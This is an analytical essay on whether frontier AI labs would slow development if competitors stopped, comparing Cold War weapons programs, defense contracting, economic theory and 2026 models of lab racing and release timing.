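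The project sped up after Germany surrendered in May 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that the staff had never worked harder to save time than between the surrender and the bombing of Japan that August. They tested the first bomb on July 16, the day before President Truman began talks with Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam.

By then officials were giving other reasons for the bomb. On April 23, General Leslie Groves, who was in charge of the project, wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the bomb should help win the war sooner and that the country would be safer if it kept its lead. Two days later, in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), Secretary of War Stimson told Truman, the new president, that the bomb would probably be ready within four months and that no other country could catch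 up for some years. Nobody seems to have concluded from this that the work could slow down.

Japan wasn't a rival for the bomb, but the war against it was the obvious reason for the Manhattan Project to keep hurrying, since each extra week of fighting killed more people. By the definition used for labs, this pressure counts as self-generated because it didn't depend on anyone else building a bomb. The term fits awkwardly, since the pressure came from the war and not from the project's own habits. A lab that hurried to finish a model because doctors were waiting for it would be in a similar position.

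The Soviet Union may also have replaced Germany as the rival. Forty years later, Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This is one man's memory, but it fits the memo about keeping a lead.

### Two billion dollars to explain

Officials also worried about justifying the cost to Congress. They had hidden the money in budgets for army engineers and for speeding up war production, and only a few legislators knew roughly what it was for. In February 1945, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson reported "growing restlessness and impatience" among the rest (*Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, 1945). The project had spent $1.2 billion and employed about 120,000 people, and rumors of waste were spreading. Albert Engel, a congressman on the subcommittee that approved army spending, was threatening to demand an investigation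 unless he learned more.

Patterson proposed to show Engel a rough breakdown of the project's spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. A week later James Byrnes, who directed the wartime economy, warned Roosevelt that the cost was approaching $2 billion and that a failure would bring a relentless investigation. According to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, when Groves and Stimson briefed Truman in April, Groves was relieved that the president "did not show any concern over the amount of funds being spent". Groves had some reason to be nervous, because Truman, as a senator, had led a committee that tried to inspect the project's plant in Washington state, and the War Department had turned it away.

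Spending on the bomb reached about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*. That gave officials a reason to finish before Japan surrendered, because a bomb that helped win the war would justify the money, while one ready a month too late might look like the most expensive mistake in the army's history. This is an inference about motive. Patterson's memo is about keeping Congress quiet and doesn't mention finishing sooner, and no document quoted here shows an official bringing a date forward because of the money.

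The project didn't slow when it lost its German rival, but it did after Japan surrendered, which suggests that the war mattered more. In August 1945, Groves expected to make at least three bombs a month. Many of the scientists then left Los Alamos, and the United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. The factories were still there and the $2 billion had been spent, but most of the urgency was gone.

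### The missile gap

The second famous case began in 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Gaither committee, which advised the president, warned that the United States was falling behind. According to Belfield, who relies on the memoir of former Pentagon adviser Daniel Ellsberg, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade.

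American satellites began returning photographs of Soviet territory in August 1960. In September 1961, an intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Ellsberg remembered a figure of four missiles, all at one site. The United States had about 40, so it was ahead on either count.

As defense secretary, McNamara still had to decide how many Minuteman missiles to buy. These were new ICBMs that could launch from underground silos within minutes. Desmond Ball reconstructed the bargaining in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980). The Air Force wanted thousands, and the head of its bomber and missile forces spoke of 10,000. Some White House advisers thought a few hundred would be enough. McNamara settled on 1,000, reportedly because it was the smallest number he could defend in Congress. The last of them went into service in 1967.

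The satellite photographs probably made some difference. If the Soviets had had hundreds of missiles in 1961, McNamara would have found it much harder to refuse the Air Force the thousands it wanted. But the final number, 1,000, looks more like a compromise between departments than a response to the photographs, because no calculation of Soviet strength gives exactly that figure.

The American missile count also stayed the same when a rival did appear. The Soviets began a large buildup in the mid-1960s and overtook the United States in ICBMs around 1970, but the United States kept its 1,000 Minutemen and 54 older missiles throughout. In Richardson's equation, this means the missile count hardly responded to the rival's level in either direction. But the count leaves out part of the American response, because the United States was meanwhile fitting several warheads to each missile.

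The Kennedy administration also told the Soviets what it knew, in a speech by the deputy defense secretary in October 1961. Belfield notes that the speech came four days after Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew an ultimatum over Berlin, and that it looked like a deliberate humiliation. Nine days after the speech, the Soviets set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. Good information had ended the mistaken belief in a gap, but the way the government used it may have made the real rivalry worse.

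### Are these two cases typical?

Belfield based the AGI gap scenario on two cases, the atomic bomb and the ICBM. In both, trusted experts urged a sprint that turned out to deter nobody. Belfield estimates that the sprints brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade and large numbers of ICBMs by about five years.

The estimate for the bomb is hard to check because it assumes that without the fear of Germany, the United States would not have built one until peacetime, when the cost would have been much harder to justify. The missile estimate has a firmer basis, because the Soviets began their own buildup about five years later.

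A third example in the essay is the "bomber gap". From 1954 to 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers. The Soviets had about 30 of the model in question in 1956 and built only 93 in total, and it couldn't reach the mainland United States.

In the discussion below the essay, one reader objected that Belfield had chosen cases that fitted the argument, and that governments also underestimate their rivals. American officials thought the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in 1949. The essay mentions this example but draws no lesson from it. Belfield replied that two cases couldn't establish a pattern, and that the essay was only a cautionary tale, meant to make people ask whether they were in the same situation. Belfield suspected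 that overestimates are more common, partly because military organizations and their suppliers get more money when the threat looks bigger, but regarded the question as open.

Another reader thought the essay relied too much on hindsight. In 1942 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and being second would have been terrible. Belfield agreed that the early decisions were defensible, but pointed out that both buildups continued after accurate information arrived, in 1944 and in 1961.

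That reply matters more here than the original argument because it concerns what people did after learning the truth. If a mistaken belief were the whole explanation, correcting it would have been enough to stop them. A third reader suggested that people who have invested heavily in a project are much less likely to abandon it, even with good evidence that nobody is racing them. The selection problem applies to this claim too. A program that quietly shrank when its rival disappeared would not make a memorable story, and the atomic bomb project did shrink after the war.

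### Contracts that follow one another

James Kurth, a political scientist at Swarthmore College, offered an explanation that didn't depend on what anyone believed about the Soviets. His follow-on imperative is the pressure to start a new weapons contract when a production line is about to run out of work. In testimony printed in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977), Kurth compared nine large American production lines with the aircraft, missiles and spacecraft they had built since 1960. When a line finished one system, it usually began another within a year, and the new one was usually an improved version of the old. For example:

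| Production line | Old system and year it ended | New system | What began, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vought | F-8 fighter, 1966 | A-7 attack aircraft | Production, 1966 |
| Boeing | Minuteman missile, 1968 | Minuteman III | Production, 1968 |
| Lockheed, California | Polaris submarine missile, 1968 | Poseidon | Production, 1968 |
| Lockheed, Georgia | C-141 transport, 1968 | C-5A transport | Production, 1968 |
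| Rockwell | Apollo spacecraft, 1972 | Space shuttle | Development, 1972 |
| General Dynamics | F-111 fighter-bomber, 1974 | F-16 fighter | Development, 1974 |

Officers regarded a big production line as a national resource and thought it reckless to let one close. The companies' managers, bankers and workers naturally agreed. So did politicians, since six of the nine lines were in California, Texas and New York, states with many electoral votes. A new aircraft needed about three years of development before production, so the armed services had to place the next order well before the current one ran out.

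Kurth counted 15 matches among 17 major contracts, but some of the matches are loose. He included the B-1 bomber as a "delayed" successor to the B-70, though its development began six years after the B-70 ended. The choice of companies also raises the count, because the nine major lines in 1977 exclude any line that had closed for lack of a new contract, and lines that survive will have had fairly steady work.

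At the same hearing Jacques Gansler, who had recently left the Defense Department, accepted the pattern but explained it differently. A company that has run out of work puts its best engineers on the next bid and offers a very low price, while a busy one can't afford to. The company that needs the work then wins on merit. Gansler also acknowledged some inertia, since an organization with tanks will tend to study another tank. As a recent counterexample, he cited the department's purchase of 300 helicopters from a company that already had orders for more than 1,000, though a competitor badly needed the business.

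Kurth replied by pointing to three contracts where higher officials had overruled the board that compared the bids. The boards had preferred Boeing for the F-111 and the C-5A and Martin for Apollo, but the contracts went to General Dynamics, Lockheed and North American (later Rockwell), respectively. Each award fitted the pattern better than the board's choice. Gansler's explanation does not easily account for these cases, because the company that needed work had lost on technical grounds. But there are only three cases, and the government kept most of the boards' other recommendations secret. Kurth accepted that Gansler was right about some contracts, and that a weapon could fit the pattern and still be worth buying, as he thought the Trident submarine missile was.

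Kurth also told the Joint Committee on Defense Production which production lines would soon need work, and what happened to them is a fairer test of his argument than his original list. He expected Boeing to get either a new ICBM or a cruise missile, and it won the cruise missile contract in 1980. He feared that Lockheed's plant in Georgia would get work the country didn't need, and in 1982 the Air Force ordered 50 more C-5s from it. Rockwell had lost the B-1 when President Carter canceled it in 1977, but President Reagan revived it in 1981. Vought never again built a new fighter of its own. Three of the four lines got work, which supports his argument, but by then Reagan was also responding to the Soviet Union with a sharp increase in military spending, which would have helped almost any contractor.

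Kurth (1984), in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, compared the imperative with other explanations. Governments might buy weapons to respond to an enemy, serve the interests of the armed services, win votes, or keep companies in business. He found the business explanation illuminating but limited, because it didn't easily account for the decision to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Strategy and the interests of the services seemed more plausible explanations for that decision. Yet the missiles that carried those warheads, Minuteman III and Poseidon, were among his 15 matches. The two findings are compatible if the need for work determined when a new missile program began and who built the missile, while other factors determined what it could do.

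That distinction limits what the imperative can explain about speed. It gives a reason to begin the next system when the last contract ends, regardless of what an enemy is doing, but no reason to hurry while the production line is still busy.

The pattern may be peculiar to the United States. *Why the Soviets Buy the Weapons They Do* applied Kurth's framework to Soviet weapons and found that the causes generally worked the opposite way, as one might expect in a country where the state was strong and society weak. *The Weapons Succession Process* (1986) instead distinguishes wartime, when results in battle determine which weapons an army wants, from peacetime, when there are no such results and the institutions that supply weapons have much more influence over how weapons change.

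### Target lists

In *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the historian David Rosenberg identified another internal source of growth. The American stockpile rose from roughly 1,000 nuclear weapons in 1953 to about 18,000 in 1960. Later estimates put the Soviet stockpile at less than a tenth of that size, so matching it can't explain the increase.

Rosenberg attributed much of the buildup to planning. Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, also chose the targets and calculated how many weapons it would take to destroy them. As intelligence about the Soviet Union improved, the command kept adding airfields, factories and command posts to the list. Each addition justified more bombs, and more bombs let planners cover more of the list.

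The required certainty of destruction had a large effect as well. Suppose a bomb has a 60% chance of reaching its target and destroying it. Two bombs per target give an 84% chance of success, three give 94% and four give 97%. A planner with 1,000 targets therefore needs 2,000 bombs if the standard is 80%, and 4,000 if it is 95%. The enemy has done nothing in the meantime. (These numbers are illustrative, and the real plans distinguished between many kinds of target.)

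In late 1960, President Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to review the combined war plan. Kistiakowsky reported that it assigned far more weapons to the targets than were necessary. This alarmed Eisenhower, but he approved the plan in December, a few weeks before he left office.

Planners needed an enemy to draw up a target list, because the targets were places in another country, but that enemy didn't have to be racing. If the Soviet Union had frozen its nuclear program in 1955, American planners would have gone on finding targets there. However, Soviet bombers and missiles were among the most urgent targets, so some of the list's growth was a response to the Soviet buildup.

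### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly built what Belfield calls the largest biological weapons program in history. Soviet officials did so at least partly because they believed the Americans were ahead and would cheat.

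The US government had encouraged that belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to pass the Soviets false information about a secret American program, apparently to make them waste money. Belfield calls the case a mistaken race, which it probably was at the beginning.

In the discussion of the essay, Belfield described a political, military and industrial complex with a stake in the growth of the Soviet biological weapons program. He said it influenced how Soviet leaders saw the need for such weapons and the money they had already spent. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of the organization that ran much of the work, described in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) how he visited former American weapons sites in December 1991 and saw that the American program had ended. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying that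 he had found evidence of one. He resigned soon afterwards and later moved to the United States, where he had some interest in telling the story this way. If his account is accurate, having a rival mattered more to the institution than finding out whether one existed.

The American program also had institutions behind it. The army had research laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a factory in Arkansas, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued for keeping the ability to retaliate. Nixon ended the program anyway, without any assurance that the Soviets would do the same.

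Ending the biological weapons program was easier than canceling a missile. Biological weapons were unreliable on a battlefield, and a country with thousands of nuclear weapons had little need of them. The program was also small and employed few people outside a handful of sites. Stopping it would have been much harder if it had supported tens of thousands of jobs in California. In 1971, Nixon turned part of Fort Detrick into a cancer research center, so many of its scientists had other work to move to.

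In 1975, a Senate committee learned that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite a clear presidential order to destroy such toxins. The amount was militarily trivial, but it went undiscovered for more than five years.

### Measuring reaction and momentum

Case studies can't show which kind of pressure is more common, so political scientists have tried statistics. Hans Rattinger (1975) examined the military budgets of European countries in NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. He found that bureaucratic momentum, the tendency of each budget to follow the last, generally explained the budgets better than reactions to the other side did.

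Charles Ostrom (1977) compared two models of American military spending from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s. In one, the United States reacted to Soviet spending. In the other, the armed services asked for money, and the president and Congress adjusted the request following their usual habits. Neither model was clearly better at predicting the budgets.

However, momentum in a budget can be a delayed reaction to a rival rather than self-generated pressure. Suppose a country's military budget each year is 90% of last year's, plus 5% of its rival's, plus a fixed sum. If the rival permanently raises its spending by $10 billion, the country adds only $0.5 billion in the first year, but the increases accumulate, and after many years it is spending $5 billion more. A researcher predicting next year's budget would find that last year's budget mattered far more than the rival's, even though the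 rival's spending caused the increase.

By the same arithmetic, if the rival then cut that $10 billion, half of the country's extra $5 billion would take about seven years to disappear. Studies like Rattinger's therefore give good reason to expect spending to continue for some time after a rival stops, but much weaker reason to think the rival had never mattered.

In *Military Technology Races*, Vally Koubi (1999) studied the development of new weapons during the Cold War rather than total budgets. American programs sped up when the United States was behind and slowed down when it was ahead, as one would expect if the pressure came mostly from the rival. This is the best statistical evidence here for the view that hurry fades without competition. However, the United States still had a rival when it was ahead, so the evidence does not extend to a country without one.

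The results conflict less than they seem to. Most of a military budget pays for salaries, bases and equipment already on order, which nobody can change quickly, but a single program's managers can add or drop a shift within weeks. A lab's compute contracts resemble the military budget, while its choice of a launch date is much more like the single program.

### From governments to companies

Weapons programs easily acquire new purposes, and this is the finding that best applies to AI labs. The atomic bomb was first meant to deter Germany, then to defeat Japan, then to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and the same people and factories served each aim. A lab that had been racing a competitor could as easily say that it was now hurrying to cure diseases. The new reason might be sincere and even correct, but the rival's disappearance would still not have been enough to slow the lab down.

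Rotblat's colleagues are a reasonable guide to what AI researchers would do without a rival. Many AI researchers also want to see whether the next experiment works, and they would still want to if every competitor disappeared. But in 1945 Rotblat's colleagues couldn't discuss their doubts openly, and a physicist who left Los Alamos had few other places to do such work. A researcher who leaves an AI lab today can usually find another employer within weeks and say publicly why they left.

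Kurth's imperative applies only partly to AI labs. A pretraining team wants its next run approved early for much the same reason that an aircraft maker wants its next order, but a lab has better alternative uses for its equipment. Kurth told the Joint Committee on Defense Production that weapons makers had mostly failed when they tried other products. General Dynamics lost so much on an airliner that it needed the F-111 contract to avoid bankruptcy. A lab can move many of its chips from training to serving customers much faster than a weapons maker can switch products, and it earns money by doing so.

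Weapons makers also had one main customer, a government that was afraid of losing them. No government yet keeps an AI lab in business by ordering models it doesn't need, though officials might start to if they came to see a lab as a national resource. For now, labs depend on many customers who can leave and who give them prompt feedback. *The Weapons Succession Process* says armies get that sort of feedback only in wartime. This should make labs less likely than peacetime arms makers to build things nobody wants, but it won't slow them down if customers want the next model soon.

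Labs also know more about one another than the superpowers did. The United States took about four years to discover that the missile gap was imaginary, while anyone can test a competitor's new model on the day it comes out. It is much harder to see what a lab is training or using internally. If every rival announced that it had stopped, managers might suspect a secret project for years, as Soviet officials suspected a secret American biological weapons program, and some of those managers would have budgets that depended on the suspicion.

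## How much of the pace would remain if rivals stopped

Many people in AI would expect a lab to slow down sharply if its competitors disappeared. A lab that releases a late or mediocre model today loses customers to a rival. Without rivals, it could spend another month on evaluations and keep the same customers. Its bonuses and launch dates would stay in place for a while, but on this view managers set them to keep up with rivals and would soon relax them. Koubi's finding that American weapons programs slowed when the United States was ahead supports this expectation.

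Sales data support it too. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. A typical frontier model lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took roughly four-fifths of the lost share, and newer models from the same company took between a tenth and a third.

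By one set of estimates, a lab that stopped releasing models would lose about 87% of its share in a year. If every lab that sells closed models stopped improving them, each would still lose about 41% of its share a year to open-weight models. The loss would fall to zero only if the makers of open-weight models stopped too.

These figures probably overstate the pressure on a lab as a whole. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, while a large company with a negotiated contract switches more slowly. The market also grew about twelvefold during a typical model's first year, so models still on sale at the end of that year were earning nearly as much in dollars as before.

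### The replacement effect

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a company without competitors has less incentive to develop its next product. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year from an old product and would earn $150 million from a better one. The new product replaces the old, so the monopolist gains only $50 million a year. A newcomer with nothing to replace gains the full $150 million. If developing the product costs the equivalent of $80 million a year, only the newcomer will do it. Economists call this the replacement effect.

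The same arithmetic applies to delay. Launching two weeks late costs the newcomer about $5.8 million and the monopolist $1.9 million, so the monopolist should accept a longer safety evaluation for the same reduction in risk.

A lab today has a product and a rival trying to take its customers, so it is in neither position. If its profit would fall from $100 million to $20 million without a new model, a model that brings profit to $150 million is worth $130 million to it. Without the rival, profit would stay at $100 million even if the lab did nothing, so the same model would be worth $50 million. In this invented example, just under 40% of the incentive to build the model remains.

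Drug companies seem to behave as Arrow predicted. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma (2021) followed unfinished drugs after one company bought them from another. Buyers were more than a fifth less likely to continue developing a drug when it overlapped with something they already sold.

Arrow considered cheaper ways to make an existing product, and a monopolist that faced no threat from new competitors. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that his result can reverse when the invention is a new product that sells alongside the old one. A monopolist can set both prices so that neither product undercuts the other, and might earn $220 million from the pair, $120 million more than before. A newcomer has to compete on price with whoever sells the old product, and might earn only $90 million. Under the paper's assumptions, the monopolist has the stronger incentive to innovate if the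 new product is better than the old one, as a lab's new model usually is.

Computer chips are another possible exception. Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon (2011) estimated that Intel would have improved its processors about 4% faster if its rival AMD had not existed. Processors last for years, so Intel had to persuade its own past customers to replace chips that still worked. A lab is under less of this pressure because its customers rent its models and keep paying while they use an old one.

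A lab that loses money overall can still have old profit to protect, because the replacement effect depends on what its existing models earn above the cost of running them. Some labs do lose money, and OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue. But Zhang and colleagues found that when outside companies ran the same open-weight model as its developer, the cheapest typically charged 27 cents for what the developer sold for a dollar. This suggests that developers have a comfortable margin on each sale.

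Growth is a better reason to doubt that the replacement effect would slow a lab much. If existing models earn $10 billion above their running costs and the next one would earn $30 billion, a lab without rivals gains $20 billion from it, two-thirds of what a newcomer would gain. In Arrow's example the fraction was one-third. Arrow showed that the incentives of the monopolist and the newcomer become closer to equal as inventions become more important, and many people at labs expect the next few models to be very important.

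### A quiet life

Arrow assumed that a monopolist maximizes profit, but real managers may prefer an easier job. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2003) studied what happened after American states passed laws in the 1980s that made hostile takeovers harder. Managers in the protected companies had less reason to fear that a buyer would replace them. These managers paid higher wages, especially to office staff, and closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones, while productivity and profits fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the managers preferred a quiet life to building an empire, since empire-builders would have opened more factories.

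Those laws removed the threat of a takeover, which is different from the threat of a competing product. Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller (2010) found that after the laws passed, profits fell only in industries with little competition, so rivals seem to have kept managers working hard even when shareholders couldn't. Later researchers questioned how much the laws had changed, because many companies already had other defenses against takeovers.

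If the quiet-life theory applied to AI labs, the leaders safest from takeover should be the most relaxed. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a majority of votes on general matters, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, yet neither company has been slow. Competition from product rivals may be pushing them to move quickly, as Giroud and Mueller's result would suggest. Or the kind of person who founds an AI lab may not want a quiet life.

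### Launches that waited

Labs have sometimes been well ahead or under little pressure to launch. Google demonstrated LaMDA, a model that could hold a conversation, in May 2021 but didn't release it to the public. The Wall Street Journal later reported that two of the engineers who built it, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pushed for a release, but executives refused, saying it didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left in 2021 to start their own company. OpenAI released ChatGPT 18 months after the LaMDA demonstration, and within 16 weeks Google opened Bard, which was based on LaMDA, to the public.

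Google's case is the clearest example of a rival changing a lab's pace, and it fits the replacement effect well. The company's search business brought in about $149 billion in 2021, and a chatbot might have replaced searches that carried advertising. Google also risked its reputation if the chatbot said something false or offensive.

ChatGPT may also have sped Google up by showing that people wanted a chatbot and would forgive its mistakes. Google would still know this if OpenAI closed tomorrow, so removing the rival would not necessarily restore Google's earlier caution.

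OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of work on making it safer and more reliable. A little over a year later, it gave GPT-4o's testers a week. This suggests that a lab with a comfortable lead takes more time, though any lab would have needed part of those six months to learn how to turn a new kind of model into a product. Even with that lead, according to The New York Times, OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out in November 2022 using an older model, partly because executives worried that another company would release a chatbot first.

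Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but decided not to release it. The company used the model for safety research and later said it had not wanted to speed up AI development. It released Claude in March 2023, once other companies' public models had nearly caught up. Another possible explanation for the delay is that Anthropic was under little internal pressure to sell a product yet. It had raised $580 million in April 2022, had few staff, and would have needed far more compute to serve the public.

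Having rivals can also make a lab more cautious. Anthropic gave not wanting to provoke its competitors as its reason for holding back a model, and OpenAI gave a similar fear of speeding up other labs as one reason for its work on GPT-4 before release. If all the other labs stopped, that reason for caution would disappear along with the pressure to hurry.

In each of these cases the lab held back a product, but there is no sign that it held back research. Google announced PaLM, a much larger model, in April 2022 while LaMDA was still unavailable. The cases are therefore decent evidence that launches would slow without rivals, but weak evidence about whether training would.

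### Labs in equations

Several papers from 2026 quantify competition between labs. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers three labs during a takeoff period, which starts when a model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for making models more capable. A higher share helps a lab reach the end of the period sooner and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. It also leaves less time for safety research, which raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three labs.

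Each lab keeps slowing down as long as another month of delay reduces the total risk by enough. Gan calls the reduction it requires a hurdle, and for a competing lab the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the rate at which they discount future money, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, r at 0.25% a month, κ at 7.5% and π at one-half, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If a common rule bound every lab, speed would no longer help a lab win the prize and each lab would count the whole risk, so the hurdle would fall to r, or 0.25% a month.

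The competing labs use half their compute for research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they use 0.06% and take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. The difference in time is much smaller than the difference in the share of compute used for research because compute doubles every six months in the model. If the labs don't compete for the prize but each still decides for itself, they take 55 months.

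Setting N to 1 in the formula leaves only r, so a lab with no rivals would also take 69 months, and about a quarter of the pace would remain. But Gan chose the value of κ so that competing labs would spend half their compute on research. The 18 months for competing labs is therefore an assumption, and the model can't show that competition is this strong. The chance of catastrophe is another assumption. If it is 25% at full speed, a lone lab would take about 48 months under Gan's formulas. If safety research never reduced the risk, no lab in the model would slow down, with or without rivals.

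Gan's lone lab also has almost none of the internal pressure described in earlier sections. It owes nothing for compute and has no investor deadline, and Gan leaves out revenue from customers. Its only reason to hurry is a discount rate of about 3% a year.

A higher discount rate can replace some of the pressure lost when rivals stop. Suppose the lab's investors insist on 2.75% a month, about 39% a year, which is high but not absurd for venture investors in a risky young company. A lone lab would then spend 3.1% of its compute on research and finish in about 37 months, so roughly half the pace would remain. With three such labs, Nr alone comes to about 8.3%. Impatience and the fact that each lab bears only a third of the risk would then explain the whole 18-month race without any contest for a prize. Impatient investors and eager competitors produce the same speed in the model, so it can't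 be used to distinguish between them.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 to 1. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed, g. Disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and it would end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at the rate α times its own speed and shrinks at the rate β times its rival's. The firms can race at full speed, or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

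Fudenberg and Koh use the values α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 in one of their examples. With these values, and assuming the risk is constant once a firm is ahead of safety, the two firms race if that risk is below 0.5 per unit of time. Each then earns more than it would if both paced themselves, so rivalry isn't forcing them into a worse outcome. Between 0.5 and 1, both would be better off pacing, but they may end up either pacing or racing. Above 1, they can sustain pacing, and racing forever is no longer stable.

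Fudenberg and Koh analyze two firms, but their equations also apply to a firm whose rival has stopped. That firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 if it races and 1 if it paces itself, so it races whenever the risk is below 1. At a risk of 0.7, it would race, whereas two active firms could agree to pace themselves. The two firms give up less by slowing down because, when both race, each cancels half of the other's gains, while a firm on its own keeps all its gains.

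The result also depends on profit growing at the same rate however large it already is, and on development costing nothing. These assumptions exclude Arrow's replacement effect, which would make a lone firm less eager to innovate. The result further assumes that each firm is a single profit-maximizer, with no departments or bonuses.

Zhang and colleagues built a simpler game from their sales data. Each month, two labs decide whether to release a model as good as current research allows or keep selling the old one. If a release costs 0.6% of the market's annual revenue, competing labs each release four times a year, and labs that cooperate to maximize joint profit release three times. If it costs 4%, competing labs release 1.5 times a year and cooperating labs 1.3 times. The cooperating labs are the nearest thing to a lab without rivals, although they still compete with open-weight models.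 Research in this game advances at a fixed rate whatever the labs do, so the game can't show whether training would slow.

| Model and assumptions | With competition | Without it | Pace that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan, 75% risk at full speed | 18 months | 69 months | 26% |
| Gan, 25% risk at full speed | 18 months | 48 months | 37% |
| Gan, 75% risk, very impatient investors | 18 months | 37 months | 49% |
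| Zhang and colleagues, releases cost 0.6% of revenue | 4 releases a year | 3 releases a year | 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues, releases cost 4% of revenue | 1.5 releases a year | 1.3 releases a year | 87% |

The low figures come from a model in which speed might destroy the company, while the high figures come from a game that leaves out catastrophe. Much of the disagreement over how far a lab would slow down without rivals may be about whether its leaders believe their own warnings of catastrophe.

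### An experiment with two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants and had each play a company developing a technology. In every round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps. The game lasted about nine rounds on average, and the player who was ahead at the end won 100 points. Unsafe choices also raised the winner's chance of a setback that wiped out all their points, up to a limit of 10%, 60% or 90%.

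The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with a 90% limit than with 60%, and that a taste for risk would explain who chose unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. In further analysis, the opponent's behavior mattered more. The odds of an unsafe choice were 80–90% higher right after the opponent made one. Players who were behind also chose unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but this result was statistically weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis.

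All 338 participants had an opponent, so the experiment can't show how people behave without one. Under the game's rules, a lone player would be certain of the prize and would earn about 109 points by playing safe for nine rounds. Playing unsafe throughout would earn an average of about 49 points with a 60% limit on the risk, and about 109 with a 10% limit. A sensible lone player should therefore nearly always play safe when the risk is high. The participants often chose unsafe even with a 90% limit, which suggests the opponent was an important cause. Running the same game with one player and a clock would be inexpensive and would show how many people rush without an opponent.

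### What people in the labs blame

People who work at labs mostly blame competitors for the pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for an international system that could slow AI development. They wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped word the petition and that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest". Dario Amodei has argued that even democracies acting together feel they must stay ahead of China. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, also named competition as the main reason.

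*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that no company can safely stop while the rest continue, and that the money already committed to data centers would also prevent a slowdown, because investors provided it expecting speed. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports at OpenAI, instead blamed the company's culture for the pace.

Executives have a reason to point to rivals, since a chief executive who says "we can't stop because they won't" can approve a launch date without taking responsibility for it. Pointing to rivals also helps a company argue for a law that would bind its competitors, and Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government limits would mainly protect the profits of today's leading firms. But a company that used competition only as an excuse would risk losing that excuse by asking for binding limits on everyone.

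Employees are more believable on motive, but they know only some of the reasons for a lab's pace. Everyone at a lab hears about a competitor's launch within the hour, while very few have read the investment contracts or know what the chief executive promised the board. An evaluator knows that the deadline is Friday and may never learn who chose it. If the date came from a financing agreement, most of the staff would probably still attribute it to competition from Google.

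Labs' actions are better evidence than their people's statements. Axios reports that Altman said the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. None of OpenAI's main competitors had agreed to stop, so rivalry does not prevent every pause. It may still prevent pauses for smaller reasons, such as an ambiguous test result.

### How to tell the causes apart

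Release dates are public, and they could help to settle the question. The two explanations make different predictions:

| Event | If rivals cause most of the hurry | If inside incentives do |
|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a model unexpectedly | Launches move forward and testing gets shorter | Little changes |
| A quarter or a funding deadline is about to end | Little changes | Launches bunch before the date and testing gets shorter |
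| A rival drops out | Testing gets longer within months | Testing stays short until targets and contracts change |

Zhang and colleagues come closest to making the comparison with rivals' releases. Their archived data include 30 frontier models, eight of them from Anthropic, and the median Anthropic model came out a week after the most recent model from another company. If the other 22 models had been released at random times over the roughly 116 weeks, a randomly timed launch would typically have come three to four weeks after the most recent one. The shorter gap looks like a response to rivals, though eight releases are too few to be sure. A larger sample would have another problem, because comparable models come out more than once every two weeks, so almost any launch closely follows a rival's.

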